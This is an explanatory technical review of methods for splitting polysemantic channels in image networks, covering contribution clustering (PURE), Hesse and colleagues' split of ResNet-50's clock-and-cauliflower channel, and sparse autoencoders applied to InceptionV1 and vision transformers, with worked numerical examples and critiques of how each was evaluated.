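Contributions can separate images that activations don't. Suppose a channel responds to both cats and cars, and its strongest images show a cat or a car on either a lawn or a road. Other channels in the same layer respond to cat faces, wheels, lawns and roads. The mixed channel's weights on the previous layer are 1 for the channels that detect cat eyes and shiny metal, and 0 for those that detect grass and asphalt.

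| Image | Activations in the layer (mixed, face, wheel, lawn, road) | Contributions to the mixed channel (eyes, metal, grass, asphalt) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat on a lawn | 3, 2, 0, 5, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| Cat on a road | 3, 2, 0, 0, 5 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| Car on a lawn | 3, 0, 2, 5, 0 | 0, 3, 0, 0 |
| Car on a road | 3, 0, 2, 0, 5 | 0, 3, 0, 0 |

The two cats' activations are 7.1 apart, but the activations for the cat on the lawn and the car on the lawn are only 2.8 apart, so k-means with two clusters sorts the images by background. The two cats' contributions are identical and are 4.2 from those of either car, so clustering on contributions sorts the images by object.

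The same reasoning holds more generally. In a 1×1 convolution, where a contribution is weight times input, the squared distance between the contributions for two images is

$$\lVert c - c' \rVert^2 = \sum_j W_{u,j}^2\,(q_j - q'_j)^2$$

This is the ordinary distance between the previous layer's activations, except that each of that layer's channels counts in proportion to the square of its weight. The distance therefore leaves out anything in the image that doesn't affect the channel being studied.

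Dreyer and colleagues found a real case like this in a channel that responds to vegetation on the horizon. The vegetation takes up a small part of most of the channel's top images. The activations for these images differ a lot because some also contain airplanes or boats, but the contributions stay similar.

### Which grouping works better

Dreyer and colleagues compared the two kinds of grouping by cropping each top image to the part that mattered to the channel and measuring the distances between the crops' CLIP embeddings. In a good split, distances are small within clusters and large between them. They tested PURE alongside clustering by activations and clustering by the embeddings of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. They treated the DINOv2 clustering as close to an ideal visual sorting.

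PURE separated the crops better than activations did in all three networks, at every cluster count from two to five. In ResNet-101 with two clusters, it came close to DINOv2. Across pairs of each channel's 50 strongest images, the distance between two images' contributions also correlated better with their CLIP distance than the distance between their activations did, again in all three networks.

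However, the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of contributions. CLIP and DINOv2 received only the crops, while PURE and the activation method worked on full images. Cropping first might have helped the activation method more than PURE, because irrelevant background affects activations but has little effect on contributions. Dreyer and colleagues did not test this.

A score based on CLIP can also penalize a correct grouping. Channel 271 of ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills. PURE is designed to separate images that differ for the model, whereas the score used by Dreyer and colleagues measures whether it separates images that look different. They ask which of the two should be the goal.

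Bağcı and colleagues later made a similar comparison in DINOv2 itself, a transformer rather than a convolutional network. They worked with activations at single positions, which reduces the background problem, though a transformer also mixes in information from the rest of the image. They made one set of subunits by clustering activations and using each cluster's centre as a direction, much like a concept vector. They made another by clustering contributions and dividing the unit's incoming weights accordingly. They used both k-means and HDBSCAN, which doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance, and added a random division of the weights as a control.

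| Subunits | Similarity of top images | Predictability from one concept | Rank by AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random division | 35.7 | 13.4 | 4 |
| Activations, k-means | 78.6 | 27.3 | 5 |
| Activations, HDBSCAN | 80.1 | 25.7 | 3 |
| Contributions, k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 | 2 |
| Contributions, HDBSCAN | 64.9 | 34.1 | 1 |

The undivided units scored 36.2 on similarity and 10.5 on predictability, so dividing them at random changed little. Most of the improvement in the other rows must come from how those methods grouped the images, not from having more units.

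Different methods score best in the first two columns. Similarity measures how alike a subunit's 100 strongest images are in DINOv2's activations. Bağcı and colleagues point out that activation clusters should do well on this, because their directions come from that space. Predictability measures how well a single concept predicts a subunit's activation across all the test images, including those that activate it weakly. Contributions were clearly better on this measure. Three vision-language models were also shown pairs of top-image sets and asked which was more coherent, and their choices favoured contributions. They ranked k-means on activations below the random division, despite the similarity score of 78.6 for k-means.

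This supports Dreyer and colleagues' conclusion with measures that don't depend on CLIP. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grouping, because the two kinds of subunit also differ in how they turn a cluster into an activation.

### When contributions mislead

PURE depends on the assumption that each concept reaches the channel by its own route. This can fail in two ways.

A channel may detect one concept through two different pathways. For example, PURE could split the images for InceptionV1's dog-head unit by the direction the head faces. A person looking at the two groups would probably notice that both show the same concept, but an automatic count of clusters would not reveal this.

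Two concepts can also reach a channel through the same earlier channels. If a single earlier channel in the example above responded to both eyes and metal and supplied all of the input, all four images would have the same contributions, and no clustering algorithm could separate them. The layer's activations would still differ, because the face and wheel channels respond to different images, so clustering by activations might work in such cases even though PURE cannot. Looking at an earlier layer might also help if the concepts are still separate there. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering contributions from several layers as future work, but they don't estimate how often concepts arrive through the same channels.

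Even when the assumption holds, the clustering can fail if many of a channel's top images come from one class. Images from one class produce nearly identical contributions, so k-means puts them in one cluster and all the other images in the other, whatever those show. This happens in ResNet-50 with channel 614, which has many lacewings among its top images, and channel 1055, which has many buckeye nuts. Clustering by activations fails on both channels for the same reason, and on others with many custard apples or shoji screens.

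Fixing the number of clusters in advance gives some channels too few clusters and others too many. Channels 141 and 1177 of ResNet-50 each seem to respond to three things, so with two clusters at least one cluster stays mixed. K-means always returns as many clusters as the user requests, so it also splits channel 1498, which responds fairly uniformly to lines. A split alone is therefore not evidence that a channel is polysemantic. The threshold of O'Mahony and colleagues lets the number of clusters vary by channel, but the user has to choose the threshold. Later methods try to set the number automatically.

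The same caution applies to Dreyer and colleagues' CLIP test for polysemantic channels. Splitting nearly any channel's crops in two makes each group more uniform, so only the size of the gap between the groups is informative. That gap was noticeably larger for a few hundred of the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50. As the number of clusters rose, the distance between them often fell. This is better evidence that most channels have fewer than five clearly separate meanings than that most are close to monosemantic, as Dreyer and colleagues take it to suggest. The distance would also fall for a channel with two meanings cut into five clusters, because some of the clusters would show the same concept.

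The gaps seemed smaller in ResNet-34 than in ResNet-101. If mixing came mainly from a shortage of channels, we might expect the opposite, since ResNet-34 has a quarter as many channels in this layer. But the two networks also differ in other ways, and Dreyer and colleagues leave the comparison for future work.

### What the strongest images leave out

Both methods use 100 images per channel. O'Mahony and colleagues chose theirs from about 130,000, so they examined less than 0.1% of the images for each channel. A concept that activates the channel at, say, 60% of its maximum may never appear in this group, even if most of the images the channel responds to contain that concept.

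The results also depend on the images used for clustering, as O'Mahony and colleagues acknowledge. Channel 35 had three images of nets, two short of the minimum of five, so a collection with a few more might have produced a third concept vector.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) instead links concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation, including ranges below the top. Taking more images would also bring in weaker activations, but it would add images that activate the channel for minor or mixed reasons, which are harder to sort.

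PURE has another problem with weaker images. It assigns every new image to the closest virtual neuron, however far away that is, so an image that activates the channel for some third reason is still grouped under one of the existing meanings. Dreyer and colleagues evaluated the clusters only on the strongest images, so their results don't show how reliable the assignment is for the rest.

### Virtual neurons are not part of the network

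A virtual neuron is the centre of a cluster. It has no weights or activation of its own, and later layers still receive a single number from the original channel. If PURE finds that channel 1929 responds to lipstick in one image and to a boar in another, that number still doesn't tell later layers which of the two was present.

This means a researcher can label the reason for an activation but can't remove the lipstick part of the channel and measure how the classifier changes. Hesse and colleagues add that standard tools such as feature visualization become difficult or impossible to apply, because they need something in the network to activate.

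Bağcı and colleagues make the same objection to the concept vectors of O'Mahony and colleagues, but it is less convincing there. A concept vector is a direction in the layer, so one can calculate an image's projection onto it and optimize an image to increase that projection, as O'Mahony and colleagues did. However, concept vectors have no exact relation to the original channel. The apple and sports vectors each combine the activity of many channels, and the two together are not guaranteed to account for what channel 35 does.

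Concept vectors therefore suit polysemanticity that arises because features don't line up with single channels, while PURE suits cases where separate inputs feed into one channel.

Gupta and Kumar present their polysemanticity score as a quick way to find promising channels before applying a slower method like PURE to each one. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which has the same first author as PURE, extends the use of models like CLIP to whole networks. It represents every neuron as a vector in such a model's space, so researchers can search a network for a concept or compare what two networks have learned.

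Other researchers have used PURE's central idea, that different concepts should reach a channel through different inputs, to change the network's structure. Hesse and colleagues replace a mixed channel with separate ones that have their own weights, using class labels to decide which inputs belong together. Bağcı and colleagues split channels without labels, by clustering contributions as PURE does.

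## Splitting ResNet-50's channel for digital clocks and cauliflowers

In a five-page paper for a 2025 CVPR workshop, Hesse and colleagues described a method for replacing a mixed channel. Their main example is channel 1660 of ResNet-50, which responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

Channel 1660 is in the network's last convolutional layer, which makes it convenient to split. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, from the library that supplied the trained network, defines this layer as a 1×1 convolution that turns 512 channels into 2,048. The layer has no bias to divide among the parts of a split channel. Its inputs come from a ReLU and are never negative, so an input's contribution has the same sign as its weight on every image.

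### Finding a mixed channel

Hesse and colleagues start their search with channels that matter a lot to at least two classes. For each image, they calculate each channel's share of the class score. They count a channel as relevant to a class if its share exceeds 0.03 on at least 75% of that class's images. The 0.03 threshold is demanding because it is about 60 times the share each of the layer's 2,048 channels would have if all contributed equally.

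The method next checks whether the two classes reach the channel through the same inputs. It averages the contribution of every input channel over the images of a class. The resulting list of 512 numbers is the average relevance vector of channel *u* for class *t*:

$$r^{(t)}_j = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x \in X_t} A_{u,j}(x) = W_{u,j}\,\bar q^{(t)}_j$$

Here *X_t* is the set of images, *A* is the contribution of input channel *j* summed over positions, and the last factor is that channel's total activation, averaged over the class. The second equality holds because the convolution is 1×1, so each contribution is a weight times an activation.

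The method then compares the vectors for the two classes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have no inputs in common. Hesse and colleagues call the channel γ-polysemantic if

$$\frac{r^{(1)}\cdot r^{(2)}}{\lVert r^{(1)}\rVert\,\lVert r^{(2)}\rVert} < \gamma$$

With γ set to 0.5, channel 1660 only just qualifies, because its cosine similarity for clocks and cauliflowers is 0.47. Cosine similarity can usually go as low as −1, but in this layer an input's contributions to two classes never have opposite signs, so the minimum is 0. A score of 0.47 is near the middle of that range, so the two classes share a fair amount of their input.

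Using class averages avoids one of PURE's problems, the risk of splitting a dog-head channel by the direction the heads face. Photographs of each breed presumably include heads facing both ways, so every breed's average would contain both pathways, and the averages for two breeds would be similar.

Averaging also hides any mixing within a class. If a channel responded to both the digits of a clock and the lamp beside it, both responses would be averaged into the same vector. The search can also miss a channel that responds to, say, grass and brick, which appear in many classes but perhaps in none often enough to pass the 75% requirement.

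### Rebuilding the channel

For each mixed channel, Hesse and colleagues insert a new layer between the 512 inputs and the channel. It holds one subunit for each of the two concepts and a residual channel. Each subunit starts with a copy of all the original weights, and the method then deletes the inputs that matter mainly to the other concept. It removes input *j* from subunit 1 if

$$\rho\, r^{(2)}_j > r^{(1)}_j$$

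and from subunit 2 if the same holds with the classes exchanged. The factor ρ controls how large the difference has to be. At 0.5, an input must contribute more than twice as much to one concept before the other concept's subunit loses it.

Inputs with similar contributions to both concepts stay in both subunits, so adding the subunits together would count them twice. The residual channel holds one copy of these shared weights, and the network subtracts it:

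$$z = z_1 + z_2 - z_{\mathrm{res}}$$

Suppose a channel has three inputs with weights 4, 2 and 6. Their average contributions are 4, 0 and 3 on images of clocks, and 0, 6 and 3 on images of cauliflowers. The cosine similarity is 9/(5 × 6.71), or about 0.27, so the channel qualifies for splitting. With ρ at 0.5, the method divides it as follows:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
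| Original weight | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Average contribution, clocks | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Average contribution, cauliflowers | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Weight in the clock subunit | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Weight in the cauliflower subunit | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Weight in the residual channel (subtracted) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Adding the two subunits and subtracting the residual channel gives back 4, 2 and 6.

In this example, each subunit fully recovers the original channel's activation on its own concept but still responds to the other concept. An average clock image produces 7 in the original channel, 7 in the clock subunit and 3 in the cauliflower subunit. An average cauliflower image produces 9 in the original channel, 9 in the cauliflower subunit and 3 in the clock subunit. Because the subunits share input, the cauliflower subunit keeps 43% of the original activation on clock images, and the clock subunit keeps 33% on cauliflower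 images.

It also complicates ablation. If a researcher sets the clock subunit to zero, the combined activation on the clock image falls to 3 − 3 = 0, as intended, but on the cauliflower image it falls from 9 to 6, because subtracting the residual channel now cancels the only remaining copy of the shared input. Removing the residual channel too keeps the activation at 9 on the cauliflower image but leaves it at 3 on the clock image. The right way to remove "clock" depends on whether the shared input is part of the concept.

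### Where the network adds the parts

As with any split by contributions, the network must add the parts before applying the ReLU to reproduce the original channel exactly. In the three-input example, adding them after the ReLU would give the same total because none of the weights is negative, but a real channel usually has some negative weights.

In ResNet-50, the parts can be summed straight after the last convolution, because the ReLU comes later. Before applying it, the PyTorch code rescales each channel and adds a shortcut, which is an unprocessed copy of the input to the block of layers.

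The shortcut also limits how much of the channel the method can split. After the ReLU, channel 1660 contains both the convolution's output and what the shortcut carries from the previous block. If the shortcut also carries a mixture of clocks and cauliflowers, splitting the last convolution does not separate that mixture.

Later layers still receive one number for the channel, so the classifier cannot use the clock subunit separately from the cauliflower subunit. The split lets researchers examine and edit each subunit, but it does not change what the network computes.

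### What the subunits respond to

Hesse and colleagues measured each subunit's activation as a percentage of the original channel's. On their own concepts, the two subunits averaged 114% and 125%. On the other concept, they averaged −9% and −21%. With the negative values placed as in the paper's table, the results are:

| Images | Subunit 1 | Subunit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 114% | −9% | 105% |
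| Concept 2 | −21% | 125% | 104% |

The separation is clear, and much better than in the three-input example. Hesse and colleagues did not compare their subunits with a random division of the weights, as Bağcı and colleagues later did with theirs. But a random division would presumably leave each subunit responding substantially to both concepts, so chance is unlikely to explain these averages.

A subunit can exceed the original channel only by losing negative weights, because it has a subset of the original weights and the inputs are never negative. Its average on the other concept is below zero only if the negative weights it kept contribute more than the positive ones.

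It is unclear from the sums whether the recovery was exact. The sum of the two subunits minus the residual channel should be 100%. A residual channel with an average activation of 5% on one concept and 4% on the other would explain the excess. The paper's text and table also differ on which subunit had which negative value. If the text is right, the sums are 93% and 116%.

### A problem with negative weights

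Lost weights could also explain sums above 100%, because the deletion rule, as printed, works properly only for positive contributions. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and an input contributes −1.0 on average to concept 1 and −1.2 to concept 2. Half of −1.2 is −0.6, which is greater than −1.0, so the method removes the input from subunit 1. Half of −1.0 is −0.5, which is greater than −1.2, so it also removes the input from subunit 2. The residual channel holds only weights that both subunits kept, so this weight disappears.

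Losing a negative weight raises the total. In this layer, a negative weight always contributes negatively to both concepts, so the error could affect any negative weight whose two contributions are similar in size.

When the sizes differ more, the printed rule puts a negative weight in the wrong subunit. Suppose an input contributes −1 on clock images and −4 on cauliflower images. It mainly reduces the channel's response to cauliflowers, but half of −1 is greater than −4, so the method keeps it only in the clock subunit. It then lowers the clock subunit's activation on cauliflower images. Without this inhibition, the cauliflower subunit's activation can exceed the original channel's. The reported averages show the same pattern, though a correct rule could also produce it with some weights.

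The error may be only in the printed formula. The code behind the results could compare absolute values, as Bağcı and colleagues' later method, DUNE, does. Three of the four people who wrote the 2025 paper also worked on DUNE, and they classify the earlier method as lossless.

If the code follows the printed rule, the negative values are probably right in the table and wrong in the text. Under that rule, the residual channel can contain only positive contributions from these images, and the lost weights are all negative. Both raise the sum of the two subunits, so a sum of 93% would be impossible.

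### How much the averages show

The method chooses ρ automatically, using the training images of both classes. Hesse and colleagues look for the value that maximizes

$$\frac{1}{|X_1|}\sum_{x\in X_1}\frac{S_1(x)}{S_2(x)} + \frac{1}{|X_2|}\sum_{x\in X_2}\frac{S_2(x)}{S_1(x)}$$

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the absolute activations of the two subunits, summed over positions. This rewards subunits that respond strongly to their own class and weakly to the other, which is almost what the reported percentages measure. Tuning one number is unlikely to fit the quirks of individual images, but it does mean that the method picked the split partly for its good score.

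A few unusual images could also determine which ρ is chosen, because the ratio becomes very large when one subunit's activation on an image is close to zero. For instance, if 99 images have a ratio of 5 and one has a ratio of 1,000, the average ratio is about 15.

The reported percentages are also averages, so positive and negative values can cancel. An average of −9% could come from images that are all near −9%, or from some at 40% and others at −58%. The subunit largely ignores the other concept only in the first case.

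Hesse and colleagues count only images on which the original channel's share of the class score exceeds 0.03, because percentages mean little when the channel is barely active. This reasonable filter keeps at least 75% of the images in each class. But the comparison covers only the two classes used to build the subunits, so it shows that the clock subunit distinguishes clocks from cauliflowers but doesn't show that it responds only to clocks.

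The difference matters most for a channel with three concepts, as channels 141 and 1177 seem to have. Suppose the channel in the three-input example had a fourth input, with a weight of 3, that was active only on golf balls. Its average contributions to clocks and cauliflowers would both be zero. Neither deletion condition would hold, so both subunits and the residual channel would keep the weight. A golf ball that activates this input at 2 would produce 6 in each subunit. The residual channel would subtract 6, so the recovery would still be exact. But both subunits would be polysemantic, which a test on clocks and cauliflowers alone could not reveal.

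The highest-scoring images give some further evidence, but they don't show how common each class was. Hesse and colleagues took the 16 images that activated a channel most, cropped the most active patch from each, and displayed six of these patches. If both classes appeared among the 16, the six included three of each. A channel with 13 clocks and three cauliflowers would thus look evenly mixed. This procedure also makes a subunit that shows only one class more convincing, since any patches from the other class would have taken up half the display.

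### Where the thresholds come from

Hesse and colleagues chose the 0.03, the 75% and the value of γ by hand. They say these settings depend heavily on the application, because with stricter settings the method finds fewer mixed channels but makes fewer mistakes. Setting the threshold γ to 0.45 would have excluded channel 1660.

They did look for outside support for γ. WordNet is a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, so that dog breeds, for example, are close together. Wn, a Python library for working with it, gives the path similarity of two meanings as

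$$\frac{1}{p+1}$$

where *p* is the number of steps on the shortest path between them. Two terms directly under the same heading are two steps apart and score 1/3, while terms nine steps apart score 0.1. Hesse and colleagues took every pair of classes that shared a relevant channel and plotted the WordNet similarity of their labels against the cosine similarity of their average relevance vectors. Almost all the pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.5 had very low WordNet similarity.

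This suggests that the threshold rarely flags channels for a concept shared by related classes, such as two kinds of dog. But this evidence is limited, because most pairs of ImageNet classes are far apart in WordNet, so randomly picked pairs would also tend to have low similarity. Hesse and colleagues also used this plot to choose γ, so it isn't an independent test of that choice. The plot also doesn't show how many mixed channels the threshold missed.

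The check also assumes that things with related names look alike. To justify this, Hesse and colleagues cite *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet* (Deselaers and Ferrari, 2011), which tested whether visual similarity is correlated with similarity of meaning. Deselaers and Ferrari also built a measure of distance between images that combines the two, which would have little purpose if either could fully replace the other.

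Polysemanticity is hard to judge when objects have unrelated names but look alike. The toy windmills and dogs' ears that activate channel 271 are far apart in WordNet, but the channel may respond to the triangles in both. Nick Cammarata makes a broader argument of this kind in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to StefanHex's summary, some units that researchers thought were polysemantic, such as ones that seemed to respond to both cars and dogs, respond to a single shape, such as a V. StefanHex considers this an important contribution but isn't convinced by the essay's larger claims.

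Clocks and cauliflowers could likewise share some visual property that nobody has named. Their average relevance vectors differ, which is evidence against a single shared cause, but a similarity of 0.47 is also consistent with a shared component alongside the separate ones.

### What an explicit split makes possible

The main argument for rebuilding the channel is that researchers can apply the same tools to a subunit as to any other channel because, unlike the virtual neurons of Dreyer and colleagues, it has its own weights and activation. Hesse and colleagues emphasize feature visualization. They generate images for the subunits with a method called MACO and present the improvement over the mixed channel's images as a benefit of the split.

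Researchers could also ablate one subunit and measure which predictions change, but they would have to decide what to do with the residual channel, which Bağcı and colleagues call uninterpretable. In the three-input example, the residual's content is clear enough because it holds the one input that both concepts use. The residual from a real channel can combine many shared inputs that have nothing else in common, so it may be as hard to describe as the original channel.

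The evidence so far comes from one layer of one network. Hesse and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer for simplicity, and because they suspected that the more meaningful concepts in late layers would be easier to separate. If they are right, channels in earlier layers will be harder to split. They also limit their claim to polysemantic channels whose concepts produce distinct activation patterns in the previous layer.

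The method also requires labels. It can separate clocks from cauliflowers because ImageNet has a class for each, but it cannot directly separate two textures that no class represents. To split a channel that mixes two such textures, a user would need to know what they are, then collect and label images of both.

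## Sparse autoencoders on convolutional networks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network, trained without labels, that learns a new set of directions for a whole layer. It represents the layer's activity at each position as a sum of a few of these directions, which replace channels as the unit of meaning.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) draw on ideas from neuroscience and signal processing. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers in the 1990s broke natural images into sparse combinations of basic patterns and found a surprising match with the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex. Conventional sparse coding algorithms search for the best combination separately for each input. An SAE instead learns an encoder that calculates the combination in one step, which makes the approach practical for large networks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton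 and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a small language model, and researchers then tried the method on image networks.

### How the autoencoder finds directions

At each position of the image, a convolutional layer with *n* channels produces a list of *n* activations, *x*. The encoder turns this list into *m* numbers and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of *x*. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

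$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

Each *d_i* is a learned direction, and *z_i* measures how strongly it is present. Researchers call the two together a feature. Training adjusts only the autoencoder, to minimize the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which discourages the SAE from using many features at once. Without the penalty, an SAE with as many features as channels could copy each channel into its own feature. It would then reconstruct the activations perfectly, but its features would be as polysemantic as the channels.

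SAEs are usually overcomplete, meaning that they have more features than the layer has channels. An invented example shows what the extra features are for. Suppose a layer has two channels. Bricks activate only the first, leaves activate only the second, and feathers activate both equally, so both channels are polysemantic. If all directions have length 1, the penalties (before multiplying by λ) are:

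| Image content | Channel activations | Penalty, two features that copy the channels | Penalty, with a third feature for feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricks | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feathers | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct every row perfectly, but the third feature lowers the penalty, so training favours the version that includes it, which also gives each concept its own feature. If bricks and leaves appeared at the same position, the channel values would be 1, 1 and the SAE would wrongly activate the feathers feature. As in the toy models, the arrangement works only if the concepts rarely appear together.

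The penalty makes the SAE underestimate a feature's strength even when it has found the right direction. If one feature is present at strength 1 and the SAE has its exact direction, the loss is (1 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 1 − λ/2. A common variant, TopK, avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest feature activations at each position.

The decoder also approximates each original channel *u* as a constant plus the sum over *i* of *z_i* times entry *u* of *d_i*. Researchers say that an SAE splits a channel into several features when several of the directions *d_i* have large entries for that channel.

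### The missing curve detectors of InceptionV1

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the first five layers of InceptionV1, an early use of the method on a convolutional network. These layers include the network's curve detectors, channels that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. Earlier researchers had studied these channels closely and found none for some orientations.

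Gorton trained the SAEs on ImageNet, using activations from ten positions per image. The sampling favoured positions with large activations, because most positions show background and produce small ones. Each SAE had more features than its layer had channels, from twice as many in the first layer to eight times as many in the last two. To test for curve detectors, Gorton showed the network synthetic curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known curve-detecting channels, while others responded to orientations between those the channels detect.

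Methods that split individual channels could not have found the missing curve detectors, because no channel was dedicated to those orientations. The layer represents curves at those orientations only through combinations of channels. However, the network may not have a definite number of curve detectors to uncover. Orientation is continuous, so an SAE with more features might divide it more finely and find more "missing" detectors.

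The SAEs also broke up several channels that were hard to interpret:

| Channel | What it seemed to respond to | Features the SAE found in it |
|---|---|---|
| 44 in conv2d1 | No clear category | Brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast, and stripe-like textures |
| 376 in mixed3b | Boundaries, preferably with fur on one side | A general boundary detector and one specific to fur, at the same orientation |
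| 359 in mixed3b | Curves in two very different orientations | A detector for each curve, and one for both |

The double-curve feature in the last row looked like a failure to separate the two curves. Gorton trained two more SAEs with higher values of the penalty λ, and the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell while those of the single-curve features rose. This supports the view that channel 359 combines two separate curve detectors. It also means that a channel's description depends on the researcher's choice of λ, much as the number of concepts in O'Mahony and colleagues' method depends on a distance threshold.

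Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and presents examples without measuring how common they are. The layers mixed3a and mixed3b consist of parallel branches with different filter sizes, and Gorton trained on a single branch of each, assuming that a feature would stay within one branch. A later SAE trained on all of mixed3b showed instead that many features are spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. The features in the original study remain valid, but the study would have missed others that span several branches.

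### Later layers and newer networks

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) applied SAEs to the middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, which include the cat-and-car unit. One concern was dead features, which almost never activate. In one SAE for a language model, only 12 million of 34 million features were alive. Bozoukov used TopK with 32 active features and made the decoder the transpose of the encoder, which reduces the number of dead features.

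In most of these layers, the features concentrated in the 5×5 branch were related to animals. Bozoukov also traced a path from features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b, through a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, to features for fluffy white dog fur and dog legs in mixed4d. The first step resembles the left- and right-facing pathways that Olah and colleagues had found among channels. Like Gorton's paper, this one relies on selected examples.

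The more recent *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applies an SAE to the last stage of a ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional design) trained to recognise aircraft. But much of the recent research on image SAEs uses vision transformers, so some of the evidence below comes from them.

### Whether people find learned directions clearer

*Local vs distributed representations* (Colin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people find learned directions easier to understand than single channels. The figures here come from the 2026 revision, for which the researchers recruited 481 participants. They started with 80 channels from 43 layers of ResNet-50. For each channel, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned a small set of directions from the layer's activations on those images, and chose the direction that was most often the strongest.

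In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel or direction and nine that barely activated it. The participant then picked which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

People can sometimes solve this task without understanding the unit. If all the strongly activating images show monkeys and the weakly activating ones don't, they can pick the image with a monkey. The second experiment therefore chose weakly activating images from the same or related classes as the strongly activating ones. The third repeated this with VGG16, an older convolutional classifier.

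| Experiment | Single channels | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, classes matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, classes matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. If participants either recognised the pattern or guessed, the middle row implies that they recognised it in about 52% of trials for channels and 70% for directions. Learned directions were easier to understand in deeper layers of both networks, while channels showed no significant trend.

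This is good evidence that a direction can be clearer than the channel it came from, but it doesn't test SAEs, because Colin and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization, an older method that approximates the activations as sums of directions without negative entries. They applied it to one channel's top images at a time, which is closer to O'Mahony and colleagues' clustering than to learning directions for a whole layer. They tested only one direction per channel, so the results provide little information about the channel's less common concepts. They also acknowledge that matching the classes only partly removed the shortcut.

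The 2024 version also claimed that networks rely more on the learned directions than on channels. In the revised analysis, setting a direction to zero changed ResNet-50's class scores no more than setting the matching channel to zero, and the difference in VGG16 was small.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people find SAE features clearer than a transformer's original units. Raters judged 640 displays per layer without knowing which kind each showed. Both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the features clearer in every layer. The advantage may be smaller in a convolutional network, because the study took its activations from the transformer's residual stream. That stream is the running total that the layers add to, and no ReLU gives it a privileged basis.

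### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE only approximates a layer's activations. In *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), standard SAEs trained on DINOv2 accounted for 84% to 90% of the variance in the activations. If the network continues from the reconstruction instead of the real activations, its predictions may change.

Researchers can avoid this by keeping the error as a separate term and adding it back, as Kim and colleagues do. The network then behaves exactly as before, and they can remove a feature by subtracting *z_i d_i* from the layer's activations. However, whatever the SAE failed to capture still affects the output and remains unexplained.

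The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct may matter more than its share of the variance suggests, because a rare concept adds little to the average error. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so in that case the other three types missed features that could be recovered from the data. In an image network, a concept that matters for only one class in a thousand could be missing from a reconstruction that has a low average error.

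SAEs can reconstruct activations accurately without learning understandable features. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained 27 SAEs on vision transformers. A language model read captions of image patches, guessed what a feature responded to, and predicted its activation on other patches. Every SAE explained at least 89% of the variance, but the average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

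Those low scores are only partly due to SAEs themselves. Captions lose visual detail, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, and one of the three SAE types they trained was barely sparse, with about half of its features active at once. The type with under 1% of its features active had average correlations between 0.28 and 0.43.

### Features that change with the random seed

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights. Fel and colleagues measured this by pairing the features of two runs to maximize the average cosine similarity within pairs, which would be 1 for identical sets. TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 activations scored 0.54. In one comparison, the second most important feature for "rabbit" had no close match in another run.

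They take a score near 0.5 to mean roughly that half of the features recur and half are new. The average alone doesn't establish that, because it would be the same if every feature had a partner about 57° away. Either way, a researcher can't treat the features from a single run as the definitive parts of a channel. Gorton's double-curve feature is somewhat reassuring, since similar features appeared in all three SAEs. However, those SAEs had different penalties, and the comparison wasn't designed to test seeds.

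Training runs may differ because each finds a different part of a larger set of real features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that, in language models, features without a counterpart in another run were often interpretable. This makes the differences between runs look less like noise, but it also means that any one SAE misses features.

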